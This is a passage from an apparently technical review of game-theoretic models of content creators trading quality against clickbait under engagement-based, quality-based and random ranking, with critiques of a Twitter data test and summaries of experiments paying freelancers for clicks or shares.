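Every row gives the creator an expected profit of zero, and no item outside the table earns more. An item with q = 0.5 and no gaming would give the user a benefit of 1.5, but its engagement would be only 0.5, lower than that of any item the rival might make. Matching the middle row's engagement without gaming would require a quality of 2, which costs twice what the slot is worth. Increasing the middle row's gaming slightly, to g = 1.6, would raise engagement to 2.1, but the user would decline the item.

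In the scrolling example, these items have a moreishness between 1/2 and 2/3 and a span of at most 1/2. Sessions last between 2 and 4 items, and each leaves the user exactly as well off as if she had stayed away.

The other parameters change the picture in different ways.

If the user's tolerance doubles to 2, creators choose g between 2 and 4 and q = g/2 − 1, which still ranges from 0 to 1. They use twice as much gaming, but quality doesn't change.

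If gaming costs 0.1 per unit instead of nothing, and t is again 1, an item costs 0.1g up to g = 1 and 1.1g − 1 after that. One item in ten now has no quality and less than one unit of gaming. The highest-quality item has g = 1.82 and q = 0.82, because its creator spends 0.18 of her budget on gaming. In a similar example with α = 0.5, the formula given by Immorlica and colleagues implies that 5% of items have no quality, so their description of the choices as uniformly spread is slightly off.

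If α is −0.5 and gaming takes no effort, users accept only items with a quality of at least 0.5. Making an item of that minimum quality takes effort equal to half the value of the slot, so it is worthwhile only if the rival creator gives up at least half the time. In equilibrium, each creator gives up half the time and otherwise chooses q between 0.5 and 1 and g = q − 0.5. Both give up a quarter of the time, leaving the user with nothing acceptable. If α is −1 or lower, the effort needed for the minimum quality equals or exceeds the value of the slot, so both creators always give up.

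With three creators and the original numbers, each chooses a quality below x with probability √x, as in the one-prize contest.

### Existence and uniqueness

These calculations assume that all users are identical. Immorlica and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium in which every creator uses the same randomised strategy exists for any finite set of user types, and for cost, benefit and engagement functions that need not be linear. Simple existence theorems for games with infinitely many choices don't apply here, because they require payoffs to change without jumps. In this contest, a creator who raises her engagement from just below her rival's to just above it goes from losing the slot to winning it, and one who adds slightly too much gaming loses the user.

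The proof uses a theorem that Philip Reny published in 1999 for games with such jumps. It first rules out extreme items, such as those whose quality alone would cost more than the slot is worth, so that creators choose from a bounded range. It then shows that, for any shared strategy that is not an equilibrium, some creator could make an item that would earn a higher payoff even if everyone else's strategy shifted slightly. The proof finds this item by taking one that already earns a higher payoff and adding a little quality to it. The extra quality raises both engagement and the user's benefit, so small changes by the rivals no longer matter.

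When users are identical and gaming costs something, the strategy above is the only equilibrium in which all creators behave alike. If gaming is free, there may be several such equilibria, but they differ only in content that nobody reads. This is because a creator who has given up can add any amount of gaming to an item that no user would accept.

The contest also has equilibria in which creators behave differently. With three creators, one can make no effort while the other two compete as they would in a two-creator contest, and none would gain by changing strategy. Immorlica and colleagues base their comparisons between ranking rules on the symmetric equilibria, in which all creators follow the same strategy, and leave the others for future work. This is a reasonable choice for identical creators who can't coordinate, but many real markets have a few large producers and many people who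 make little effort.

### Why better content carries more clickbait

In the model, creators who put in more quality also put in more gaming, although people often think of clickbait as a substitute for good work. If users are identical and gaming is costly, Immorlica and colleagues prove that of any two items creators might make, the one with more gaming has at least as much quality. This holds in every equilibrium, including asymmetric ones.

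Quality and gaming are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable to the creator. When t = 1 and gaming is free, one extra unit of quality adds one unit of engagement directly and lets her add another unit of gaming before the user objects, so engagement rises by two units. Without the added gaming, she would get only half that increase. Likewise, a creator who wants more gaming needs more quality to make it tolerable. A thoroughly reported investigation can keep its readers despite a lurid headline, but a thin story under the same headline would lose them.

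The prediction is much weaker when users differ. The general theorem shows only that items fall along several lines, one for each level of tolerance, and that quality rises with gaming along each line. It doesn't show whether quality still rises with gaming when the lines are combined.

Suppose half of users have a tolerance of 1 and the other half a tolerance of 3, with two creators, α = 1 and free gaming. In the equilibrium that Immorlica and colleagues derive for tolerances this far apart, each creator is equally likely to make either of two kinds of item. Everyone would accept the first kind, which has g between 1 and 1.5 and q = g − 1. Only the more tolerant users would accept the second, which has g between 3 and 3.75 and q = g/3 − 1, so its quality is at most 0.25. On average, the second kind has 2.7 times as much gaming as the first and half as much quality. Across all items, the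 ordinary correlation between quality and gaming is about −0.34. The rank correlation, which depends only on how the items are ordered on each measure, is about 0.06, whereas it would be 1 if users were identical.

The prediction also depends on users being able to recognise gaming and refuse it. If readers can't tell how good an article is until they open it, and the creator is paid for the click, the creator has no need to compensate for clickbait with quality. Munger's hit-and-run sites, for example, got their clicks with invented stories. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge an item in advance. For clicks on YouTube, they reinterpret the acceptance condition so that a user whose benefit falls below zero leaves the platform instead of declining the video. This fits poorly with the rest of the model, because by the time a disappointing video drives a user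 off the platform, its creator has already had the view, and most of the lost business would have gone to other creators. The model therefore fits gaming that users can see, such as an angry tone, better than it fits clickbait in the narrow sense of a headline that withholds information.

### A test on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction with data from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023, participants rated the top ten tweets in their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, from "not at all" to "extremely".

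Immorlica and colleagues used the anger rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, as the measure of gaming. As the measure of quality, they used the number of favourites (now called likes) that the tweet had received. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two:

| Tweets | Engagement-based feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Non-political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

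Angrier tweets had more favourites in every case, and the relationship was statistically significant in all cases except non-political tweets in the chronological feed. In plots judged by eye, the whole distribution of favourites also moved upwards as anger increased, so an angrier tweet was more likely to pass any given number of favourites.

These correlations are weak. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently from one another, which would obscure any relationship. Participants also rated 74% of the tweets in the engagement-based feed and 82% of those in the chronological feed as not angry at all, which probably weakened the correlations further. A small positive correlation neither strongly supports the model nor counts against it, because the model predicts a rank correlation of 1 with identical users and 0.06 with the two types of users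 above.

The positive correlation in the engagement-based feed is probably not due to chance, but the data contain much less independent information than the paper's p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁶ implies. The paper describes the data as coming from 1,730 participants, but according to Milli and colleagues, the 1,730 are completed surveys from 806 people, more than half of whom took part more than once. A standard test treats every rating as independent, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, and the same tweets and accounts appeared repeatedly. Elon Musk alone wrote about 8% of the tweets in the engagement-based feeds.

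### Do favourites measure quality?

The bigger problem is that the test measures quality by favourites, which are a form of engagement. Engagement in the model is q + g, not q alone. If anger attracts favourites directly, angrier tweets will have more of them even if every tweet has the same quality. Immorlica and colleagues expect better tweets to get more favourites when the level of anger is held constant, which is plausible. But their test compares tweets with different levels of anger, so it can't distinguish angrier tweets being better from angrier tweets getting more of a response.

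There is some reason to suspect the second. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that the content with the highest predicted engagement very often scores badly on other measures of quality because it is clickbait, spam or misinformation. In the model, the most engaging items also have the most clickbait, but creators put the most work into them, which is hard to believe of spam.

Immorlica and colleagues also note in a footnote that favourites go up with many of the other emotions in the survey, including positive ones. They chose anger because they expected it to make users worse off, and they say the results for positive emotions have no clear interpretation in their model. A simpler explanation for all of these results would be that people respond to emotional tweets, whether or not the emotion is a trick and whether or not the author put any work into them.

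Favourites also depend on how many people saw the tweet. The median tweet had 744 favourites in the engagement-based feeds and 39 in the chronological feeds, partly because tweets in the engagement-based feeds were older (a median of 15 hours, compared with an hour and a half). Authors' audiences in the engagement-based feed ranged from 487 followers at the 5th percentile to almost 19 million at the 95th. The correlations don't adjust for any of this, so they would be positive if popular accounts simply tended to be angrier.

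Twitter's ranking probably added to the problem. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that in the weeks before the survey the algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets without any likes by about 88%. The algorithm shows tweets with likes to more people, who then give them more likes. Milli and colleagues found that it favoured angry tweets, so those tweets would have collected extra likes through exposure alone. The chronological feed has the same problem, because a tweet that appears there may have earned its likes in other people's engagement-based feeds.

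The ranking could also hide a positive correlation between quality and anger. A tweet can reach the engagement-based feed by being very good or very angry, so the two may look like alternatives there even if they tend to occur together across the platform. This could explain why the correlation for political tweets is lower in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one.

Favourites usually show approval, which gives them an advantage over signals such as replies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X often reply to posts because they disagree with them, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. But approval is a reaction to the whole tweet, so it is closer to the user's benefit than to quality. In the identical-user example, every item gives the user the same benefit of zero, so a perfect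 measure of approval would not vary with gaming.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Part of the correlation comes from mixing two kinds of tweets. In the engagement-based feed, the figure for all tweets (0.131) is higher than the figure for political tweets (0.092) or non-political tweets (0.048) alone. This suggests that political tweets were both angrier and more popular than the rest. That difference doesn't show whether an individual author who puts more effort into a tweet also makes it angrier. The separate figures are a fairer test, and the one for non-political tweets in the chronological feed is close to zero. Immorlica and colleagues expect people who write about other subjects to use other kinds of gaming, which an anger scale would miss.

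The model also leaves out some differences between creators. A newsroom with a large budget can pay for better reporting and also hire a good headline writer. Quality and gaming would then be positively correlated even if readers never rejected any content. Anger isn't always a trick, since someone who has uncovered a scandal may have good reason to be angry, and readers may be better off knowing about it.

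A more informative test would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as ratings by judges who see an article's substance without its headline. It could then check the model's distinctive claim, that quality and gaming are linked because users are willing to walk away. Quality should rise faster with gaming where readers are less tolerant, because each extra unit of gaming then takes more quality to offset. The link should weaken or disappear where readers can't see what they are getting until after they click.

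## What users get under three ranking rules

Creators respond to the ranking rule as well as to each other, so a comparison of rules has to account for how each rule changes the content. Immorlica and colleagues do this in a model where creators compete through quality and gaming. They compare engagement-based ranking with quality-based ranking and random recommendation. Quality-based ranking is an idealised benchmark because platforms can't observe quality directly. Random recommendation picks at random among the items a user would accept, and they chose it as a weak baseline because it rewards effort on neither quality nor gaming.

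### The same audience under each rule

Suppose there are two creators, gaming is free (γ = 0), and every user has a tolerance of 1 and a baseline utility of 1. The figures below are calculated from Immorlica and colleagues' published equilibrium strategies.

| | Engagement-based | Quality-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality consumed | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Engagement | 7/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| User welfare | 0 | 5/3 | 1 |
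| Creators' total profit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total surplus | 0 | 5/3 | 2 |

Under engagement-based ranking, each creator picks a quality q between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and adds gaming of q + 1. The more engaging of the two items is therefore the higher-quality one, and the higher of two such draws averages 2/3. Its gaming averages 5/3, so its engagement averages 2/3 + 5/3 = 7/3 and its benefit to the user averages 2/3 − 5/3 + 1 = 0. Each creator spends 1/2 on average, so together they spend the full value of the slot.

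Under quality-based ranking, creators gain nothing from gaming, so the contest becomes the simple one-prize contest. Quality consumed is again 2/3, but with no gaming, engagement is also 2/3 and the user gets 2/3 + 1 = 5/3. Creators again compete away their profits.

Under random recommendation, effort doesn't change a creator's chance of reaching the user, so neither creator makes any. The user gets the baseline utility of 1, and each creator reaches the user half the time.

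Users therefore consume content of equal quality under engagement-based and quality-based ranking, and the difference in their welfare comes entirely from clickbait.

The result that creators don't game under quality-based and random ranking depends on which equilibrium is chosen. When gaming is free, a creator under these rules neither gains nor loses from it unless it makes users refuse her item. If creators added as much gaming as users would tolerate, user welfare would be zero under all three rules. Immorlica and colleagues use the equilibrium without gaming. This seems the right choice, because even a tiny cost would lead creators to drop gaming under quality-based and random ranking, while under engagement-based ranking they would keep nearly all of it.

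Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and α is positive, user welfare is strictly lower under engagement-based ranking than under random recommendation. This holds for any tolerance, any number of creators and any gaming cost below 1. It happens because every item creators make under engagement-based ranking, except one made with no effort, is worth less than α to the user.

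If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit from engagement-based ranking or random recommendation, and random recommendation no longer rewards creators who make no effort. With α = −0.5, both creators under random recommendation produce content of quality exactly 0.5, the least that users will accept, and break even. Under the other two rules, with gaming still free, quality consumed averages 0.58, but each creator opts out half the time, so the user sometimes finds nothing acceptable. Quality-based ranking gives her a benefit of about 0.21.

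Immorlica and colleagues infer that engagement-based ranking may fail to keep users in the long run, especially if they can move to a rival platform. However, *Ranking by engagement* reports that experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones consistently find substantially higher long-run retention and more time spent among users with the engagement-ranked feeds. These experiments don't quite refute the inference. They typically change the feed for some users while creators keep producing for the platform's main ranking, so they leave out the creators' response, which drives the model's result. A chronological feed also differs from a random choice among acceptable items. Still, anyone who uses the theorem to predict that users will leave has to explain why the experiments find the opposite.

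### Why total surplus favours doing nothing

Quality-based ranking gives the highest user welfare, but random recommendation gives the highest total surplus, at 2 compared with 5/3 for quality-based ranking. The difference arises because the two creators compete for one prize under quality-based ranking, and a third of their effort goes into work that the user never sees. With very many creators, the wasted share rises to about half.

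This is a weak argument for random feeds. Total surplus weighs a unit of user benefit the same as a unit of creator profit, but the model doesn't justify equal weights, since the reward of 1 per display is only a convenient unit. If a unit of user benefit is worth w units of profit, the weighted surplus is 5w/3 under quality-based ranking and w + 1 under random recommendation, so quality-based ranking is better when w is above 1.5.

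The result also requires equally skilled creators. Suppose one of the two can make quality at half the usual cost. Under quality-based ranking, she still picks any quality from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, but her weaker rival now makes no effort half the time. Quality consumed drops to 7/12, or about 0.58, because the stronger creator faces less pressure. But the creators waste less effort, and the stronger one earns a profit of 0.5. Total surplus is 1.58 + 0.5 = 2.08, slightly more than under random recommendation, where it is still 2.

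### Costlier gaming and lower quality

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical, the quality they consume under engagement-based ranking falls as γ, the cost to creators of clickbait, rises from 0 towards 1. Quality consumed under quality-based ranking doesn't depend on γ, so engagement-based ranking matches it only when γ is 0.

To see why, take the same two creators with t = 1 and α = 1. A creator never spends more than 1, the value of the slot. An item with any quality in it carries gaming of q + 1, which costs γ(q + 1), so the best item she could afford satisfies

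q + γ(q + 1) = 1, or q = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.5, the best item has a quality of only 1/3, and gaming takes up two-thirds of its creator's budget. Each unit of gaming now uses more of the budget, but gaming still takes half as much budget as quality to produce the same engagement, so the creator keeps gaming and has less left for quality.

The same reasoning gives exact averages. The probability that a creator's quality is at most q is γ + (1 + γ)q, so a fraction γ of items have no quality at all. Averaging the better of two draws from this distribution gives

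quality consumed = (1 − γ)²(2 + γ) / (3(1 + γ)).

User welfare is simpler. The user gets a positive benefit only when neither item has any quality, which happens with probability γ². In that case neither creator has used up the user's patience. The winning item's gaming averages 2/3, which leaves the user a benefit of 1/3, so

user welfare = γ²/3.

| Gaming cost γ | Quality consumed | Gaming consumed | Engagement | User welfare |
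|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1.667 | 2.333 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.338 | 1.317 | 1.654 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 1.056 | 1.194 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.033 | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.188 |

As γ rises from 0 to 0.5, the quality a user consumes falls by almost four-fifths, but she is better off because she avoids 0.61 of gaming while losing only 0.53 of quality. The theorem is right about quality, but in this case quality consumed is a poor measure of user welfare.

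Tolerant users gain even more from costly gaming. With two creators, user welfare is γ²t²α³/3 as long as γtα is at most 1. If t = 5 and α = 1, it reaches 1/3 at γ = 0.2. Beyond that point creators put nothing into quality and compete only in how much gaming they can afford. At γ = 0.5 the user keeps a benefit of 0.73, not far short of the 1 she would get from random recommendation. (The theorem as stated has quality falling strictly all the way to γ = 1, but the formula behind its proof already puts quality at zero once γtα reaches 1.)

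The theorem covers only gaming costs below 1. Above 1, a unit of gaming costs creators more than a unit of quality, so they stop gaming, and engagement-based ranking produces the same content as quality-based ranking. In the example, crossing this threshold raises quality consumed from almost nothing to 2/3 and user welfare from 1/3 to 5/3. A platform that makes clickbait somewhat harder to produce loses quality, but it regains all of it once clickbait is harder to produce than quality. The change would presumably be more gradual on a real platform, where creators differ in how easily they can produce either.

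A result from strategic classification seems to conflict with the theorem. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who face a sequence of thresholds and can meet them by honest effort or by gaming. In a simulation where honest effort has a cost of 1 per unit, no sequence of thresholds produces any improvement when gaming has a cost below 0.28 per unit. Low-cost gaming displaces effort there but accompanies more effort in the content contest, probably because readers can refuse a bad article. Creators have to offset clickbait with quality, and the lower the cost of clickbait, the more of their budget goes to quality. People who game a threshold don't have to offset it with honest effort.

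Penalties can also backfire in other settings. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) shows that a detector of machine-written text can lead some writers to produce worse work, even when the penalised feature lowers quality, because they stop using LLMs for tasks that LLMs did better than they do.

### Whether platforms should publish their algorithms

Immorlica and colleagues use the theorem to argue for transparency. A creator who doesn't know how a platform measures engagement has to spend effort finding out before she can game it. Publishing the formula would save her that effort, lower γ and so raise the quality that users consume. Immorlica and colleagues see a possible benefit in Twitter's decision to publish its recommendation code in 2023, and they encourage other platforms to do the same. They accept the common worry that publication invites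 gaming, but argue that quality rises anyway.

One problem with the argument is that when users are identical, a lower γ, which makes gaming easier, never leaves them better off in this model. Their welfare falls as γ falls if α is positive and stays at zero otherwise. Creators make no profit at any γ. The platform gains in the example, because cutting γ from 0.5 to 0 nearly doubles engagement. Quality could still matter beyond its effect on users, for instance if careful reporting helps people who never read it by keeping officials honest, but the model doesn't include such people.

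The argument is about the one-time cost of learning the formula, but γ in the theorem is a cost on every unit of gaming. Suppose instead that learning the formula costs a creator K and gaming is then free, with t = 1 and α = 1 as before. Creators stay honest with probability K. At K = 0.5, quality consumed is 0.29 and user welfare is 1/3. Publishing the formula lowers K to 0, which raises quality consumed to 2/3 and lowers user welfare to zero, much as before. But if K is 1 or more, nobody learns to game, so quality consumed is already 2/3 and user welfare is 5/3. Publishing then leaves quality unchanged and lowers welfare to zero. The case for transparency is therefore strongest when many creators have already worked out the formula.

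A similar argument exists for hiring. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that screens job applicants on one feature that makes them more productive, such as education, and another that is only correlated with talent. If the firm keeps its algorithm secret, applicants don't know what the second feature is, so it still sets talented applicants apart. If the firm publishes the algorithm, everyone can easily copy that feature. Talented applicants then have to invest more in education to stand out, which can leave the firm better off. But in most cases where the firm prefers to publish, applicants prefer secrecy because they bear the cost of the extra education.

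Both models therefore predict, for different reasons, that publishing the algorithm can increase real effort without making the people subject to it better off. In Wang and colleagues' model, the firm keeps updating its decision rule, so a feature that everyone copies stops counting for much. The platform in the content contest keeps rewarding clickbait at the same rate however many creators use it.

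X, formerly Twitter, has since gone further than it did in 2023. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that on 13 August 2026 it released the working weights of its "For You" feed, which count copying a link to a post 40 times as much as a like. The code also gives bonuses to new authors and penalises posts that draw negative reactions. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, adds that the release includes the system that filters problematic content. About two weeks later, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians and marketers what the code meant for native video, reply chains and posts with links.

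This supports the first step of the argument, that publication makes the metric easier to learn. It doesn't show whether the advice led anyone to make better posts. Some of the advice concerns format, such as uploading a video directly instead of linking to it, which doesn't necessarily improve quality or game the metric. Publishing the filter could also make it easier to game the metric in ways the filter used to stop.

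### When users differ in tolerance

The theorems so far assume that all users have the same tolerance. When tolerances differ, creators can specialise, and competition between them weakens.

Consider again the audience split evenly between tolerances of 1 and 3, with two creators, α = 1 and free gaming, where each creator is equally likely to make a mild item that everyone accepts or a heavily baited one that only the tolerant half accepts. The three rules then compare as follows:

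| | Engagement-based | Quality-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality consumed | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 2.13 | 0.67 | 0 |
| User welfare | 0.11 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Creators' total profit | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

With identical users and free gaming, engagement-based ranking matched quality-based ranking on quality consumed. Here it delivers less than a third as much. The less tolerant users get no benefit, and a quarter of the time they find nothing they would accept because both creators make baited items. The tolerant users gain only when both creators make mild items. Their average benefit is then 8/9, which comes to 1/9 when averaged over all users and all occasions. Each creator earns a profit of 0.25, more than with identical users, because half the time they aim at different people.

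Immorlica and colleagues prove that the loss of quality can be much larger. They consider two creators with free gaming and divide users into N equal groups, spaced so that 1 + t, where t is tolerance, grows by a factor of 1 + 1/N from each group to the next. With ten groups, tolerance runs from almost 0 to about 1.4. This spacing makes it unprofitable to please two groups at once. To match the crudest bait aimed at the next group with an item her own group will still accept, a creator needs a quality of 1/N, and the effort of producing it cancels the gain from winning the next group. So she never chooses a quality above 1/N, and quality consumed is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 under quality-based ranking. This upper limit is 0.1 with ten groups and goes to zero as the number of groups grows.

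Creators also make nothing specifically for the most tolerant users. With ten groups, they target only the seven least tolerant, and with very many, about 63% of the groups. The remaining users see items made for less tolerant users, so they get some benefit.

### When engagement ranking loses engagement

The same division of the audience can lower engagement, the platform's own measure of success. When the content is fixed, picking the most engaging acceptable item maximizes engagement by definition. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it may not once creators respond to the ranking rule.

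Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, even with only two groups of users. Suppose half of users have a tolerance just above 0 and the other half a tolerance of 0.5, with everything else as before. Creators mix the same two kinds of item in the same proportions, but now neither group will tolerate much gaming. Engagement averages 0.21 among the less tolerant users and 0.61 among the others, or 0.41 overall, compared with 0.67 under quality-based ranking. Low tolerance limits what creators can gain from bait, and the split audience gives them little reason to invest in quality.

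The theorem applies to large numbers of groups, though numerical estimates in the paper suggest that it holds for two or more. With very many groups, engagement is about 0.34 under engagement-based ranking, half its level under quality-based ranking.

The result holds only if users have little patience. In the two-group example, the advantage of quality-based ranking disappears if the more tolerant group's tolerance rises above about 1.1, and with tolerances of 1 and 3, the platform would lose more than two-thirds of its engagement by switching to it. When all users are the same, engagement-based ranking always gets at least as much engagement as quality-based ranking. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform interested only in engagement might still do well to rank by a rough measure of quality taken from occasional user feedback. That could be good advice for some platforms but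 greatly reduce engagement on others, and a platform would have to know how its users' tolerances are spread to tell which.

### When engagement ranking beats random recommendation

Differences between users can also rescue engagement-based ranking from its worst result. Immorlica and colleagues show this with the version of the model based on scrolling, where a user who gets v from each item and whose time is worth 1 per item has a benefit of

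(v − 1)(1 + q) − g.

A user's tolerance for gaming is v − 1, so the users who tolerate the most gaming also enjoy the content most. The linear version lacks this link, where an item made without effort is worth α to everyone.

Suppose there are two creators, gaming takes them no effort, and half of users value each item at just over 1 while the other half value it at 1.1. Under random recommendation, creators make no effort, so the first half of users get almost nothing and the second half get 0.1, an average of 0.05. Under engagement-based ranking the average is 0.079, close to the 0.083 under quality-based ranking. Creators aim about nine in ten items at the first half of users, who tolerate almost no gaming. Those items therefore contain almost none, and the second half get quality with hardly any bait.

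When the keener half of users values each item at 2, random recommendation gives users an average of 0.5 and engagement-based ranking only 0.17. Under engagement-based ranking, creators now gain by aiming half their items at the keen users, with enough gaming to cancel those users' entire benefit. The keen users benefit only when both creators happen to aim at the other group.

Engagement-based ranking leaves users better off than random recommendation when they are nearly alike and worse off when they are very different. Immorlica and colleagues prove both cases for two groups and leave the general comparison open. The favourable case also depends on how enjoyment is linked to tolerance. Under engagement-based ranking, the less tolerant group always loses its whole benefit. That loss is small if those users hardly enjoy the content, but in the linear version they lose the full baseline utility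 of 1, more than the other group can gain.

### Loosening the assumptions

All the results for users with different tolerances assume two creators and a gaming cost of zero, while the theorems for identical users allow any number of creators and any gaming cost below 1. Some results are also more robust than others to other changes.

The choice of equilibrium affects the numbers more than their order. With three creators, quality consumed when gaming is free is 0.6 if all three behave alike and 2/3 if one doesn't participate. But when users are identical and gaming is costly, engagement-based ranking can't beat random recommendation in any equilibrium, because creators never make an item worth more than α to users.

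The assumption that creators are identical matters more, since a single creator with lower costs was enough to change which rule has the higher total surplus. This assumption is common. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* lists identical cost functions among its limitations, along with the assumption that quality is directly observable. Quality-based ranking also requires quality to be observable.

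Each creator in the model makes one item, and the results on quality and engagement for mixed audiences depend heavily on this. If gaming is free, a creator could put several headlines on the same article, one for each level of tolerance, and the platform would show each user the most lurid version she accepts. Creators would then compete for the whole audience with a single level of quality, and quality consumed would return to 2/3 however many groups there were. In the example with tolerances near 0 and 0.5, engagement would rise from 0.41 to 1.08, so engagement-based ranking would again come out ahead on that measure, but every user's benefit would be exactly zero.

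These results depend most on the assumption that users can judge an item before accepting it, because that is the only reason creators offset gaming with quality. If users with t = 1 and α = 1 instead open whatever the platform shows them, and the platform pays for the view, two creators put everything into gaming. Quality consumed is then zero at every γ, and user welfare is 1 − 2/(3γ). Welfare is −0.33 at γ = 0.5 and 0.11 at γ = 0.75, so making gaming harder (raising γ) helps users without reducing quality. If users behave like this, publishing the algorithm only makes gaming easier.

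## What experiments and platform data show

In the models, creators who earn from attention use tricks to get it, and the tricks work. Researchers can test both assumptions by paying writers in different ways and measuring what readers click on and learn.

### Paying writers for attention

Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, hired 149 freelancers through the online marketplace Fiverr, usually for $20 each. The freelancers specialised in social media copy or in summarising research. Each read a page or two about each of four published studies, on subjects such as sleep and vaccines, and wrote a headline and a three-sentence summary of each study for the general public. Together they wrote 595 summaries covering eight studies.

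The freelancers could also earn a $5 bonus for meeting their assigned goal. Those who had to inform got it if a reader correctly answered questions about the research. Those who had to win clicks got it if a reader chose to read more, and those who had to go viral got it if a reader expected their summary to be among the most shared. Serra-Garcia paid for expected rather than real shares to avoid spreading misleading summaries.

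Coders who didn't know how a writer was rewarded split each summary into single statements and compared them with the source pages. When writers aimed to inform, a summary averaged 5.5 statements, of which 4.3 were accurate, 0.35 were inaccurate and 0.84 had no counterpart in the source. Writers who wanted clicks included 0.61 fewer accurate statements, and those who wanted shares included 0.82 fewer. They replaced these with material of their own, such as a remark that readers must have heard the rumours about vaccines and autism. The number of inaccurate statements hardly changed.

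The style changed too. The share of summaries with an exclamation mark rose from 5% to about 28%. The share that addressed the reader directly ("you will learn how to sleep better") rose from 15% to 32% under the click bonus and 41% under the sharing bonus. The share of writers who mentioned who or what the researchers had studied fell from 48% when the aim was to inform to 39% under the click bonus and 34% under the sharing bonus.

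Writers therefore gamed the sharing bonus mostly by leaving things out, which is close to the narrow definition of clickbait. The finding that they didn't write more falsehoods is a little weaker than it sounds, though. Under the bonus, about 41% of summaries drew a conclusion that the study they described did not support, such as telling readers to change their diet because of a correlation, compared with 29% when the aim was to inform, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

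This part of the experiment tested whether creators game when rewarded for it, and they did. It provides little evidence about the prediction by Immorlica and colleagues that quality and gaming rise together, because the freelancers were summarizing research that others had already done. A summary had room for only five or six statements, so anything a writer added to attract attention pushed information out. Unlike a journalist who can spend another week on a story, the freelancers could not improve their work by doing more research.

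The freelancers also knew they were in a study, had accurate material in front of them and had no reputation with readers to protect. Because each bonus came with matching instructions, the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of being told what to aim for. To check realism, Serra-Garcia compared the headlines with what people had published online about the same eight studies. Among writers aiming for clicks or shares, 44% of headlines matched the source material, more than for tweets (31%) but less than for blogs (50%) and news sites (60%). The rest were about the topic in general, and almost none were wrong.

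### What readers learned

Serra-Garcia then showed the summaries to several thousand people in the United States. Some saw only summaries and answered multiple-choice questions about each study's finding, sample, method and conclusion, earning $0.10 per correct answer. Others saw a feed-like list of eight summaries and could click on any of them to read the pages the writers had worked from. Half of each list came from writers who aimed to inform, and the other half from writers who aimed for clicks or for shares.

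| | Writers aim to inform | Change when they aim for clicks | Change when they aim for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 20% | +5 points | +4 points |
| Correct answers, summary only | 57% | −5.5 points | −6.8 points |
| Correct answers, all readers | 62% | −2.8 points | −6.2 points |
| Correct answers, all readers, from memory | 53% | −2.4 points | −2.5 points |

The click rates combine two experiments, one in which readers could look at the text while they answered and one in which they answered from memory. The second and third rows cover only readers who could look at the text. "All readers" includes both those who clicked through and those who read only the summary.

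People who clicked learned a lot, getting about 82% of answers right regardless of the writer's aim, though slightly fewer when the aim was shares. So clickbait leaves everyone who reads only the summary knowing less, but makes up part of that loss by persuading more people to read further. On these figures, about a third of readers would have had to click on the clickbait summaries to make up the whole loss, and only a quarter did.

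Serra-Garcia describes the overall losses as small, which is fair for three of the four. The exception is the 6.2-point loss from summaries aimed at sharing when readers could consult the text. One likely reason is that these summaries got no more clicks than the informative ones in the experiment where readers could keep the full pages in front of them. The extra clicks in the table come from the other click experiment.

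The losses are smaller when people answer from memory, because they forget details such as the sample and the method even when the writer included them. People rarely have an article open when they need its information, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to everyday life.

People take something from a headline even if they never click, and in this experiment 75–80% of readers never did. The contest models leave this out because they assume that a user who declines an item gets nothing from it, good or bad. Readers who didn't click lost most on questions about who or what a study had examined. With the summary in front of them, 51% could answer for an informative writer's study, compared with 38% for the other two kinds of writer. Readers of those other writers were also about 3 points more likely to choose a sample closer to the American public than the real one, a guess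 that favoured the study.

Another 501 people read summaries and then said whether doctors officially recommend five behaviours, such as eating certain vegetables to prevent cancer. Doctors recommend only one of the five, the measles vaccine. Even after reading the informative summaries, between 50% and 72% wrongly thought that doctors officially recommend the diets and a rocking bed. Clickbait summaries worsened a combined index of beliefs and intentions, but Serra-Garcia had not planned the index in advance, and the effect on each of its parts is only marginally significant. For ethical reasons, she chose only studies with harmless advice, so the experiment can't show how clickbait affects readers when bad advice is dangerous.

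User welfare includes more than knowledge. Nobody asked these readers whether they enjoyed the summaries or thought them worth their time, and they may have valued livelier writing.

### Whether clickbait wins clicks

Serra-Garcia's click-seeking writers got more clicks, but a similar experiment with news headlines had a different result. In *The effects of an experimental attention economy on the production and consumption*, 599 people wrote headlines for 896 others to read. Some writers competed with other headlines for clicks and were paid for each one, while others had an incentive to be informative. The writers paid per click more often produced headlines that left out information or didn't fit the story, as Serra-Garcia's did, but those headlines got no more clicks. Readers were more likely to click on headlines they rated as informative, which the researchers had not expected.

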